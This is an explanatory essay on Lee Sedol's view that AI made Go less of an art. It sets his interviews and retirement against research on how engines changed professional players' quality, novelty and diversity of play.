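# Lee Sedol on how AI changed Go: art, imitation and creativity

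## What Lee Sedol said about AI and Go

Lee Sedol (born 1983) is a South Korean former professional player of the board game Go. In March 2016 he lost a five-game match to AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, and in November 2019 he retired. In interviews since then, he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) made Go less of an art.

Go comes from ancient China, and Koreans call it baduk. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever holds more territory at the end wins. Nobody can calculate a game to its end from the opening, so players rely on judgement and on knowledge handed down from earlier games. That knowledge includes joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that players long regarded as fair to both sides.

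An engine is a program that plays Go and evaluates positions by estimating a player's chance of winning, called the win rate. AlphaGo learned first from about 30 million moves by strong human players and then from games against versions of itself. It picks the move with the best chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. The win rate comes with no explanation, so a person can play an engine's move without understanding why it is good.

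Lee turned professional at twelve, reached 9 dan, the highest rank, and won 18 international titles. Koreans knew him for unconventional, creative play. Before his match against AlphaGo, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost the first three games, won the fourth after playing a move that the Chinese champion Gu Li called divine, and lost the fifth. AlphaGo also played a celebrated move, the 37th of the second game, which most professionals would not have considered.

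### Why he retired

Lee submitted his letter of retirement to the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees South Korea's professional Go players, on 19 November 2019, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He was 36. He explained his decision to the news agency Yonhap, and CNN (2019) carried the remark people now remember, that even if he worked his way to number one, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated".

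The remark is a complaint about rank. An engine had taken the top place, and no amount of work would win it back. A player who saw Go purely as a contest, and not as an art, could have said the same. But sprinters do not retire because motorcycles are faster, so something besides rank was probably at stake for Lee. He partly explained what it was in later interviews.

AI was only one of his reasons for retiring. Lee gave Yonhap two others in the same interview, according to Robitzki's *Human Go Champion Who Lost to AI Says Machines Cannot Be Defeated*. He had already left the Korean professional league over the way it handled money, and as a South Korean he could not play in the leagues of China or Japan. In February 2013, three years before he played AlphaGo, he had already announced a plan to retire within three years and move to the United States to promote Go.

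Lee kept playing for more than three and a half years after he lost to AlphaGo. He won about 63% of his official games in 2017 and 2018, compared with 84% in 2010, his best year. Some of that decline may be due to age, since he had already had a weaker year in 2013, when no engine was close to his level. Lee has always said that AI played a large part in his decision to retire, but the loss to AlphaGo does not fully explain it.

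Lee played his farewell match in December 2019 against HanDol, a South Korean engine that had already beaten the country's top five players. He had a two-stone handicap in the first and third games, so he began each with two stones on the board. He told Yonhap that he expected to lose the first game even with the handicap. He won it, then lost the second game, played without a handicap, and the third. Three games against a different program are weak evidence of how much engines had improved since 2016, but neither Lee nor the organisers seem to have thought it odd for a champion to accept a head start.

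### "Academic and artistic": the interview of June 2020

Seven months after the letter, on 17 June 2020, Lee appeared on *You Quiz on the Block*, a talk show on the South Korean channel tvN. According to Kim's *Lee Sedol* (2020), he said he had learned Go with "an academic and artistic approach", and when AI emerged he began to question whether it was really that valuable. He said that if he could turn back time and learn Go again, he would not become a professional. He attributed his one win against AlphaGo to luck, though he had told Yonhap it was due to a bug in the program.

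Lee was already making the argument about art within months of retiring, on an entertainment programme, so he did not come up with it years later, in the later interviews, to give his defeat some dignity. He tied it to the value of the game he had spent his life on. At least in Kim's account, he did not yet say that players copy engines. He regretted instead that professionals can easily find and study many other players' games online, which was not the case when he started. He added that this was the trend of the times and that he could not call it bad. Some of what Lee misses therefore began to disappear with the internet, which made it easy to borrow from other people.

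Lee Sedol's comments about Lee Chang-ho in the same broadcast may help explain why losing to a machine hurt him as it did. Lee Chang-ho was the world's leading professional when Lee Sedol began, and throughout his youth Lee Sedol could not match him. He called Lee Chang-ho "truly the AlphaGo of that time" and practically a god of Go. In 2001, Lee Sedol won the first two games of a final against him, lost the next three, and cried bitterly. He beat Lee Chang-ho two years later, but said he never felt that he had completely surpassed him.

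Lee had looked up to a stronger player before, and it had given him a reason to work. By his own account, that work no longer achieves anything when the stronger player is an engine. A human champion has bad days, grows older and can lose to a younger player with new ideas. By 2019 Lee no longer believed that any of this applied to AI.

### The New York Times interview of July 2024

On 10 July 2024 *The New York Times* published an interview with Lee by Daisuke Wakabayashi and Jin Yu Young. Other outlets soon retold it, mixing Lee's words with the reporters'. The distinction matters because the reporters wrote the sentence closest to the claim about art.

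Lee said of his defeat, "Losing to A.I., in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing," as quoted in The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports him saying that he had expected AI to beat humans eventually but believed the time had not yet come. He said he could no longer enjoy playing, so he retired.

That differs from the reason he gave Yonhap in 2019, the week he left, which was that nobody could reach the top. Losing his enjoyment of the game is compatible with that reason, and one may well have caused the other. But he was recalling his decision almost five years later, so the later account should not simply replace the earlier one.

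Lee's most widely repeated remark is about creativity. "People used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation," he told the newspaper, but since AI came, "a lot of that has disappeared". "That" could mean the awe, in which case people still invent things but others are less impressed, or it could mean creativity itself. The Asia Business Daily opens its report with the second reading, writing that things people once revered, such as creativity, have disappeared. The Decoder takes Lee to be worried about a change in human values, which fits the first.

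The first reading is more natural, since the sentence is about awe. The choice of reading affects how his claim can be checked, because records of professional games can show whether players still find new moves but not whether anyone admires them for it.

According to the Asia Business Daily, the New York reporters wrote that Lee used to see Go as an art in which players expressed their own character and style, and that the ruthless efficiency of algorithms had since taken its place. The Decoder's version strays further, turning this general observation about players into a claim that the algorithm shattered an extension of Lee's own personality. Neither outlet presents these words as a direct quotation from Lee. He did think of Go as an art, and had said so on television four years earlier, but the contrast with ruthless efficiency is the reporters' phrasing and should not be quoted as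 his.

Lee has complained on several occasions that players now study from an "answer sheet", his term for the moves an engine recommends. He used the term at Google Korea in March 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, and again in August 2026, when he told Yeon (2026), in *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*, that art ought to have no right answer. He made much the same point to *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026, and a forum thread started by smatovic (2026), *Article*, includes the passage.

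Much of the New York Times interview was about how AI would affect other people. Lee had started lecturing about AI, and he wanted to tell audiences what he wished he had known before he faced AlphaGo. "I faced the issues of A.I. early, but it will happen for others," he told students and parents at an education fair in Seoul, and he warned them that it might not be a happy ending. According to The Decoder, he advised his 17-year-old daughter to study something that AI could not easily replace, and thought it was only a matter of time before AI was everywhere. He also conceded that AI might create new jobs, but this point is only paraphrased, so it is hard to say how much weight he put on it.

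Lee was still involved in Go, running an academy that taught the game to children. This suggests that, for him, professional competition had lost its value but the game itself had not. At Google Korea, he said that if he lived his life over, he could imagine learning Go again and enjoying it, but he balked at making it his profession.

### A warmer account, from the same year

Lee (2024), *8 years later*, is a short text Lee wrote about the match for Google's blog, and its tone is much lighter. He admits that he thought Google was inviting him to a casual experiment and that he expected to win easily. He recalls being amazed by the moves AlphaGo found, and argues that in a game as complex as Go a program "has to be creative, not just calculative". He writes that Go became more popular in Korea after the match and that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. He says he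 is quite optimistic about the technology, provided people set clear principles for it.

Google, which owns AlphaGo's maker, published this text to mark the twentieth anniversary of Google Korea, an unlikely occasion for complaint. Still, the text need not be mere politeness. Lee evidently felt free to complain, since he also made his remark about the answer sheet in an interview with Google Korea on 19 March, the day of that visit.

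The blog post and the July interview can also both be sincere. Someone can think that an engine plays creatively and teaches students a great deal, and still regret what this does to the standing of human invention. The belief that engines are creative may even contribute to the regret. If a program produces brilliant moves all day, a brilliant move from a person is bound to seem less impressive.

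The optimistic side of his view has since become more prominent. In a July 2026 talk reported in the Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol, Ten Years After the AlphaGo Match* (2026), he said AI had widened the skill gap because the top players make better use of it. In September, he said Go had shown that human ability rises quickly as people understand AI better and learn more from it, according to Jang's *AI Advances After AlphaGo* (2026).

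### Four claims

Lee tends to move from one complaint to the next without distinguishing them, and journalists have condensed them further. He makes at least four claims, and any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

1. **Go was an art and is less of one now.** Lee has said in his own words that he learned it as an art. Whether it has become less of one depends partly on what an art is, so facts about how people play cannot decide the matter alone.

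2. **Players study by copying engines.** This is a claim about behaviour, and game records bear on it directly. They show more easily that a player made the engine's move than whether the player understood it.

3. **People admire originality less than they did.** Here Lee is talking about spectators and fellow professionals, and he offers his impression as evidence. Players could be inventing more than ever while the public cares less.

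4. **Lee himself lost his enjoyment of the game and his purpose in it.** On this he is the best witness there is. He told Yeon that he had hoped to advance the game and show others the way, and that AI left him to understand and follow instead. His testimony does not establish that other players feel the same.

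## Go as an art without a right answer

At Google Korea in March 2024, Lee said that a Go player ponders alone and then "two people meet to create a single masterpiece", The Asia Business Daily reported. The finished game is a joint work because each player supplies half the moves, even though each is trying to beat the other. Lee seems to have seen Go as an art since childhood. In September 2024, he told an audience at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) that he had accepted Go as a discipline and an art in the fifth grade, shortly before he turned professional, according to UNIST's magazine.

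AlphaGo was a poor partner for this kind of work. Lee said at Google Korea that Go players talk about the rhythm of a game, and that AlphaGo had none. He compared playing it to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, and said it played so well that he felt alienated. Some Japanese professionals describe the game in similar terms. Go is also called *shudan*, or "hand talk". Hirofumi Ohashi explained the term in the University of Tokyo's *Go, music and AI* (2023) as each player knowing what the other is thinking without speaking. In the same conversation, Asami Ueno said she often chooses her first move by her opponent's mood, and may open unexpectedly if they look nervous.

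All of this is missing from a game against an engine, but professionals still play their tournament games against people. If by art Lee meant only a joint work by two people, AI would have left it largely intact. His complaint depends on his other description of art, as something without a right answer.

### The argument from the answer sheet

Lee told Yeon in August 2026 that art has no right answer and should have none, but that since AI appeared, players have in effect studied from an answer sheet. He had been blunter in a November 2024 lecture at Seoul National University, saying that when players imitate AI, "it's just a board game", according to The Asia Business Daily's *9-dan Lee Sedol Becomes Professor Supporting AI Research*.

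1. Art has no right answer.
2. An engine in effect supplies one for Go.
3. Players study by reading it.
4. So Go, as players now study it, is less of an art.

Game records can help to test whether players really study like this. The first two steps are open to argument without them.

Go had a right answer long before there were engines, which is a problem for the first step. The game has no dice or hidden information, and it must end if the rules forbid repeating a position. With unlimited time, someone could start from every finished board and work backwards to the empty one, marking each position with the best result the player to move can force. There are far too many positions for anyone to do this, but the best result still exists. Players have even been estimating it through komi, the extra points White receives for moving second. A fair komi is the margin by which Black would win under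 perfect play. According to Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, komi began at around 3.5 points and gradually rose to about 7.5 as players refined their estimate.

So if art strictly excludes right answers, Go was never an art. Lee can reply that a right answer nobody can look up makes no difference to a player. In 1995 a professional choosing between two openings had to rely on judgement and take responsibility for it, just as if there were no right answer. This is probably what Lee means when he says that players study from an answer sheet "in effect". On this reading, AI changed what players can know, and the first step should say that an art leaves its practitioners to judge for themselves.

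Earlier students also had something like an answer sheet, since they memorised joseki and took their teachers' word. Morse says that a student could always test a theory by asking stronger players, but would probably have had to go to Asia to find enough of them. From Lee's perspective, the difference from AI is that a human authority could make mistakes that a gifted pupil might expose, and young players made their names by doing so. A pupil who copied a master could hope to surpass them one day. Painters and musicians have long justified learning by copying in the same way.

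### How good the answers are

Engines have not solved Go, so they can only give estimates, though these seem to be very good. Morse believes that a perfect player would beat KataGo, a freely available engine, by less than one full stone (about 14 points), and probably by no more than komi. Morse is a teacher, and this is a guess based partly on how narrowly the best engines beat one another. Still, no human comes near KataGo's level.

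The engine also gives no reasons for its estimate, so a student has to find them. Morse describes doing this with KataGo, which gives an expected margin in points as well as a win rate. He forms a theory that a certain way of playing would gain him half a point, tries it, learns that it loses three points instead, and then has to work out why. This is closer to an experiment than to reading an answer sheet, provided the student forms a theory before looking at the engine's move.

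Lee seems to accept that the reasons behind AI's moves matter. At a talk in September 2026, he said that a player who understood about three of every ten AI moves could rank among the best, according to Jang. He also told an audience in July that AI had widened the gap between players, the Seoul Shinmun reported, whereas an answer sheet that everyone could read equally well should have narrowed it. His observations suggest that AI's answers are useful only to people who can work out much of the reasoning themselves.

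The answers are sometimes wrong, too. An attack described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by tricking it into serious blunders. Morse said in 2026 that further training had mostly fixed this weakness, but he believes many other blind spots remain.

None of this weakens Lee's position much. Even an imperfect answer sheet can discourage people from thinking for themselves if it is right far more often than they are, and a professional who disagrees with an engine is usually mistaken. Shin Jinseo, the South Korean who is the world's top player, has pointed out moves in his own championship games where he believes KataGo's recommendation was an error, but few others could do this with any confidence.

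Morse also makes an observation that supports Lee's view more than any of these objections weaken it. In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap and won two. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading, which means working out sequences of moves in advance, but worse at judging the positions they led to. Shin would read two lines to completely different positions, one winning by nine points and the other by seven or eight, and be unable to tell which was better.

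If Morse is right, engines are strongest in the part of the game where a player's taste had the most freedom, though most people would expect the machine to calculate and the person to judge. A capturing race left little room for self-expression, but experts could disagree for a lifetime about whether to take secure territory or build influence towards the centre.

### Three moves, almost equal

An engine usually evaluates several moves in a position, and their scores are often close. The figures below are invented. It is Black's turn, about 30 moves into an even game.

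| Move | Win rate for Black | Expected margin | Kind of game it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.0% | 0.4 points | Secure corner territory and a quiet game |
| B | 51.5% | 0.3 points | A large, loose framework in the centre |
| C | 51.0% | 0.2 points | An immediate fight |

Black wins one fewer game in a hundred with C than with A, provided that the engine is right and both players go on to play as well as it does, though neither will play that well. Even the best professionals make mistakes much larger than a fifth of a point, so a player who is good at fighting and dislikes quiet games may well win more often with C. The choice therefore depends on the player's strengths and temperament.

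The 0.2-point difference between A and C may not be real. Between perfect players, each position leads to one fixed margin, and margins can differ only by whole points, so the two moves are either equal or at least a full point apart. The 0.2 reflects the engine's uncertainty about which is the case. Ueno worries that a much stronger engine might leave players fewer options and make the game half as fun. It would remove options wherever it found that one of two such moves was better, but in other positions it might show that the moves were equal.

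The win rate also leaves out much of a game's character. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added stones at random, and recorded which predictions shifted together. Across many games, this measure of tension was largely independent of the win rate. Two positions can be equally good for Black even though one is nearly settled and, in the other, every move affects several groups. A player may prefer one of them for reasons the win rate doesn't measure.

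Still, small concessions to style add up. Twenty choices that each give up 0.2 points lose four points in all, easily enough to lose a close game. Some positions also leave no room for taste. In the middle of a fight, an engine might estimate a 54% chance of winning after the best move and 38% after the next best. How much freedom an engine's evaluations leave a player depends on how often each kind of position comes up, which can't be determined from an invented example.

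Lee could accept all of this and still object that a player who picks C is choosing from the engine's list. He made his reputation with moves that would not have been on anyone's list, and he found out whether they worked by playing them. Once players have seen the percentages, they need an excuse even to choose C. Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, an essay by a strong Korean amateur who studied philosophy, describes the same feeling after AlphaGo, that individuality had become "mere bias" and uniqueness "nothing more than obstinacy".

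That goes too far as a description of Go, since a preference between equal moves isn't a bias in any damaging sense. But it is easy to believe as a description of how it feels to study with a screen full of percentages. The example supports a more modest conclusion than Lee's, that engines have narrowed the range of moves a player can defend and removed some of the uncertainty in which players used to defend them.

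### Rank, pleasure and the role he wanted

In explaining his retirement, Lee has described losing the top rank, his enjoyment of the game and a role he had expected to fill. A person could lose any one of these without losing the others.

The loss of rank is the easiest to dismiss, because tournaments exclude engines and Shin is still the best player in the world in the sense that matters to most fans. The loss of pleasure is harder to argue about. Lee's comparison of playing AI to hitting a ball against a wall doesn't explain why he stopped enjoying Go, because nearly all of his games between 2016 and 2019 were against people. Perhaps he first lost the pleasure of preparing for games, in the hours of solitary pondering that he counted as half of the art. That is a guess, but it would explain why he complains so much about how players study.

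The role is the most specific of the three. Lee told Yeon he had taken for granted that by showing others the way he would also inspire them. Once he had to follow AI instead, being a professional lost its meaning for him. In LG AI Research's published dialogue *AI Scientist & AI Victor*, he said it was frightening that something he had given thirty years to could lose its meaning in an instant.

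A thought experiment from the same dialogue helps explain why this mattered so much to him. Lee said that if a master from one or two hundred years ago came back to play him, Lee would probably win, but only because he had studied what players had discovered since, not because he had a better mind. On this view, each generation of Go players inherits knowledge and adds to it, and a great player is someone whose additions last. A humans-only tournament or a better mood at the board could not give him back the chance to make such additions.

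Engines arguably still leave work for people who want to show the way. Somebody has to explain why a strange move is good before other players can use the idea, and finding an explanation can be creative. Lee would presumably call this following, since the engine found the move first. He has a point, but the role was always open to only a handful of players in each generation. Most professionals never changed how others played, and Lee doesn't suggest that they weren't artists. Losing the role explains why he left the profession better than it supports his claim that Go became less of an art.

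It also helps explain his view that amateurs may have gained. In the forum thread *Google's recent interview with the legendary Lee Sedol 8 years after AlphaGo*, one viewer of the Google Korea video summarises him as saying that professional Go had become less enjoyable but amateurs could enjoy the game more, mostly because they now have a strong player at home. Amateurs had no top rank to lose and never expected to lead the way, but they lacked strong teachers. Go Magic's essayist recalls that only professionals and people who could afford lessons used to have them.

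According to the same notes, Lee advises people not to study with AI until they have learned the basics. Morse now sees weaker players call a move right or wrong with far too much confidence because KataGo agrees. When he was learning, he would look over a lost game, guess at what had gone wrong and try something else next time. He thinks treating Go as an answer sheet is the most "toxic" way to approach it, because players become frustrated when they can't find the answers. He took up the game only after AlphaGo beat Lee, so he isn't nostalgic for an older way of playing.

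### Whether people admire originality less

Lee was well placed to notice whether people still hold originality in awe, and a change in how they watch Go might support him. It is hard to work out who is ahead, because a viewer has to count perhaps 60 points for each side and then judge the unsettled groups and areas, which strong players do much better than weak ones. Some broadcasts now do this for viewers by showing KataGo's win rate as a bar, along with the expected margin in points. Morse finds the display useful for following a game and says broadcasters decide whether to use it based on their audience and their own tastes.

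A display like this probably changes how a surprising move feels. Viewers once had to wait, sometimes for an hour, to find out whether a bold move was brilliant or foolish, and the commentators could be just as unsure. Now the bar may drop within seconds, and the audience sees a mistake. If the bar holds steady, the move may well have been on the engine's list already. But the display can also help a beginner see that a strange move is good, and perhaps admire it, when they would otherwise have dismissed it. Morse's account shows that the bars exist and help people follow the game, but not which of these effects is larger.

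The moves fans remember and the matches they pay for are partial evidence against Lee's view. Go Magic's essayist writes that even people who don't know Go recall the winning move from Lee's fourth game, while nobody seems to remember AlphaGo's moves from the other four. The second claim is exaggerated, since AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. In 2026, wealthy Korean fans paid for Shin's match against KataGo, put up a large cash prize and a car, and reportedly plan to hold a match every year. People can evidently still be in awe of a human player. But the opponent in both cases was a machine, so neither is strong evidence of how fans would receive an original move in an ordinary game between two professionals.

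Lee now sometimes uses AI as the standard for human play. In the LG dialogue, he said the Go world hopes that players who work with AI will become so strong that people ask whether a human is really playing.

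## What game records show about imitation and creativity

On 23 May 2017, in the first game of a match against AlphaGo, the Chinese champion Ke Jie played the seventh move on a 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. People in the commentary room gasped. Players normally saved that move for the middle of the game, and AlphaGo was the only player known to risk it in the opening, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017).

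A player who invades at the 3-3 point, under an opponent's 4-4 stone, usually takes the corner but lets the opponent build a wall facing the centre. Players had long believed that the wall was worth more than the corner while the board was nearly empty, so they approached the 4-4 stone from the side and left the invasion for later. Engines rated the early invasion highly, and professionals began playing it.

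Ke broke with human tradition by borrowing a move from a program, so the move could count as evidence of novelty or of imitation. Researchers who study game records try to distinguish quality, novelty and diversity. Quality is an engine's estimate of how good a move is, novelty is how far a game departs from earlier games, and diversity is how much the games of one period differ from each other. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement about AI and creativity to confusing novelty with diversity in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*. If every professional had copied Ke the following week, their games would have been novel but similar to each other.

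### Better moves and earlier departures

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they compared the win rate after the player's move with the win rate after the move KataGo chose, then subtracted the difference from 100 to get a quality score. If KataGo's move led to a 54% chance of winning and the player's to 51%, the player scored 97.

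A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move at which its sequence of moves differs from every earlier game in the database. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50. The score tends to fall over the years even if players are as inventive as ever, because the growing database makes it harder to play a new sequence.

Quality improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also rose sharply, despite the growing database. Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players, so stronger newcomers alone do not explain the rise.

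They then asked whether the two changes were connected, with a regression that estimates a move's quality from whether it came before or after superhuman engines arrived and whether it was the novel move of its game:

quality = 0.598 × (after AI) − 0.608 × (novel) + 0.515 × (after AI and novel) + adjustments for the player and the move number

Adding up the terms gives the following averages, in percentage points of win rate, with ordinary moves before AI set at zero.

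| | Before AI | After AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

Before AI, the move where a professional departed from previously recorded games was on average 0.608 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was only 0.093 points worse.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who played at the old standard. That would raise KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning from 50% to about 68%.

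The regression gives less support to the paper's title, which credits the improvement to novelty. By this definition, a game has at most one novel move. If about one move in 60 is novel, novel moves account for only about 3% of the total gain. Many of the other moves followed a novel one, in positions nobody had seen before, so novelty may have helped indirectly. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

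Their index also has little to do with artistry. A pointless third move that nobody had tried before would score 57. The move that won Lee his game against AlphaGo was the 78th, too late for the index to register. AlphaGo's celebrated 37th move would almost certainly not have counted either, since 99% of games have departed from earlier recorded games by move 21. The index measures how early players stop following earlier games, which is some evidence of independence but doesn't show whether their next moves are beautiful or surprising.

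### Could players have memorised it?

If professionals were only memorising an engine's moves, as Lee's talk of an answer sheet suggests, the quality of their play would rise without their understanding Go any better. Novelty could rise too, because a move learned from an engine counts as new the first time someone plays it in a tournament. Shin and colleagues tested this memorisation hypothesis in five ways.

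They first excluded every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of moves. The quality of the remaining 60% still rose after 2016, so copying KataGo's first choice cannot explain all of the improvement. But an engine usually lists several good moves, and the 60% would include a memorised second choice, as well as any move copied from a different engine that didn't match KataGo's first choice. KataGo appeared only in 2019, so anyone who studied with an engine before then used a different one.

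Next they looked at later moves. By move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that has never occurred before, so nobody can have memorised the best move for the whole board. The quality of play still rose for moves 21 to 50, though apparently not for moves 51 to 60. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come from memorising whole games, but weaker evidence that it didn't come from memorising corner sequences, because two players can start a joseki at move 25 that both know by heart, even if the rest of the board is new to them.

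A third test examined players' replies immediately after an opponent first departed from the engine's moves. These replies also improved, even though a memorised sequence of engine moves no longer applies at that point. However, players can also use an engine to find answers to common mistakes and memorise them.

The other two tests concerned novelty. The first counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and players still departed from recorded games at an earlier move after 2016 than before. Here too, though, they could have copied KataGo's second choices or moves from other engines. For the second test, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games that an engine had played against itself, dated just before superhuman engines arrived, so that anything players had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed, but at 60 moves a game,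 600,000 moves is only about 10,000 games, probably a small part of what professionals have explored in private.

Together, the tests make it very unlikely that memorisation explains everything, which is all that Shin and colleagues claim. Youngblood and colleagues go further in their review, writing that AlphaGo's moves raised novelty and quality in human openings "without direct copying". The tests don't establish this, because some players could have copied a great deal while others, or the same players later in the game, worked out their own moves.

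An earlier study gives better evidence that players learned something. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) scored 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. The quality of play barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016. It improved markedly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero was released as an engine that anyone could download. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had played, but with Leela Zero a player could try a different move and see how the win rate changed and how the engine would reply. Professionals who were doing military service and could not use engines did not improve.

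Seeing AlphaGo's strong moves was evidently not enough to make players better, even though they could copy those moves as easily as anyone else's. Players improved once they could experiment with an engine at home. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaGo's public games covered few positions, while an engine recommends a move in any position, which also makes memorising easier.

The improvement was also confined to the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, professionals played no closer to the engine's standard than before. If they had absorbed general principles from engines, they should have played at least somewhat better in the middle of the game too, unless positions there are too complicated for the principles to help. Preparation at home would produce this pattern, because it helps most while the game still resembles what the player studied.

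People can both copy a strategy and understand it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people chose routes through networks of rewards and losses. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much larger rewards later. In groups made up only of people, just one participant in 600 discovered it. Another 15 groups started with three machine players that had found the strategy. Each new generation of participants watched someone from the previous one, copied the moves, and then tried to solve new networks. In 9 of these 15 groups, the strategy survived through four human generations, and roughly a third to a half of the participants could describe it in their own words.

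People can therefore start by imitating a machine and come to understand the principle. But this principle can be stated in one sentence, which is rarely true of the reason an engine rates one Go move above another.

### Fewer ways to play a corner

The best evidence for Lee's complaint is that professional opening play has become less varied. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined records of nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It counted how often each sequence of the first eight alternating moves occurred in the first corner that the players contested. For about 15 years, the four most common sequences made up between 8% and 13% of the total. After strong engines became available in 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that professionals had almost never played before reached 18.7%.

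Choi and colleagues also calculated a concentration index by squaring each sequence's share and adding the squares. The result is the chance that two randomly chosen games from the same year used the same sequence. It rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

By the engine's estimate, the new sequences were fairer to both players than the ones they replaced, so quality rose as diversity fell. Novelty also rose, which is consistent with the fall in diversity. Suppose 100 games used 50 different corner sequences between them, and each game matched an earlier recorded game for 14 moves. If 100 later games use only five corner sequences but each departs from the earlier recorded games at move 11, the later games are more novel despite being less diverse.

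The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten sequences made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of professionals began, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the best players can make more use of an engine because its moves come without explanation and take great skill to understand. That is plausible, but the best players also have the most to gain from careful memorising, which would produce much the same figures.

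After 2017, professionals spent less time on these corner sequences and more on later parts of the game, where preparation helps little. They seem to play much of the corner from memory and save their thinking for later. "Answer sheet" is a fair description for those first few moves, whether or not the players also understand the answers.

Human moves have also grown more like engine moves in general. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of moves from 300 years of human games with those of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. The players' moves matched the engine's more and more often over that period, with a steep rise since 2017. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people may be copying the engine's solutions and passing them on. But any improvement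 in play would make people's moves more like a strong engine's, just as two pupils learning arithmetic will increasingly give the same answers without copying each other.

### Four centuries of first moves

Over a longer period, AI's effect on openings looks much smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. He concentrated on Black's first move and White's reply, which shape much of what follows. To measure diversity, he calculated the effective number of openings:

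effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each opening's share of the games. Four equally popular openings give an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 70% of the games and the others have 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6, because most games use the same opening.

Diversity by this measure began to fall around 1985, when openings with stones on two neighbouring 4-4 points became very popular. It reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before Lee played AlphaGo, and rose moderately when strong engines arrived. Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from year to year. That figure jumped in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. There had been a far greater upheaval in the early 1930s, when young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen experimented with radically new openings.

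Beheim links the long decline to a shift in the community of players from many small groups to a few large ones. Ideas spread faster in a well-connected community, and everyone settles on the same ones sooner. This fits Lee's regret, in 2020, that professionals could so easily study each other's games online. Youngblood and colleagues accept Beheim's conclusion that the disruption from AI was modest and short-lived. They warn that anyone who blames AI for convergence must separate its effect from the effect of the networks through which players encountered it.

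The warning is reasonable, but two moves are a very small part of a game. Ke's invasion came on the seventh move, so Beheim's main measure could not have detected the best-known change engines caused. Beheim found a similar brief jump in moves three to five. When he traced openings through the seventh move, the continuations from the popular pair of 4-4 stones had multiplied during the internet era, then narrowed again once strong engines arrived. That agrees with what Choi and colleagues found in the corners.

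The concentration of corner sequences stayed flat from 2003 until 2017 and then suddenly tripled. Engines are by far the most likely cause. The internet and larger communities can explain a decline that started in the 1980s, but they cannot easily explain this timing.

Players may have had little to copy from AI in the first two moves, because engines that learned without human games arrived at much the same first moves as people had. Beheim takes this as a sign that centuries of human trial and error had worked. AI did overturn some of the traditional play after those moves.

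Beheim's records run three years past those of Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, which both end in 2021. He found that change in the first two moves had slowed by then, but this doesn't show whether corner play has become more varied again. It might have if players have since learned that several moves are nearly equal and choose among them by taste.

### More unsettled boards

Cerioli and colleagues followed professional games up to 2026 and looked well beyond the opening. Their measure of tension between the unsettled parts of a board treats groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. The strength of the link between two of them is:

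w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19

The first factor weakens the link as the distance d between the two grows, with L setting the scale. The second is large if KataGo's forecasts for them tend to shift together. The E terms depend on how many empty points a group touches or how large a contested area is. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these link strengths. It grows when many parts of the board are strongly linked at once. Cerioli and colleagues averaged tension across games at each move and added up the averages for the first 200 moves.

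Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then began to rise around 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its earlier level. The trend is statistically significant, but it is fitted to 12 averages, each based on about 150 games. The games come from a limited set of major tournaments, several of which did not exist before the 1990s, so changes in the mix of events and nationalities could account for part of the rise.

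Engines can't fully explain the rise either. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were far weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them. Something else was probably making games more complicated before 2016, and AlphaGo's successors then increased the complexity further.

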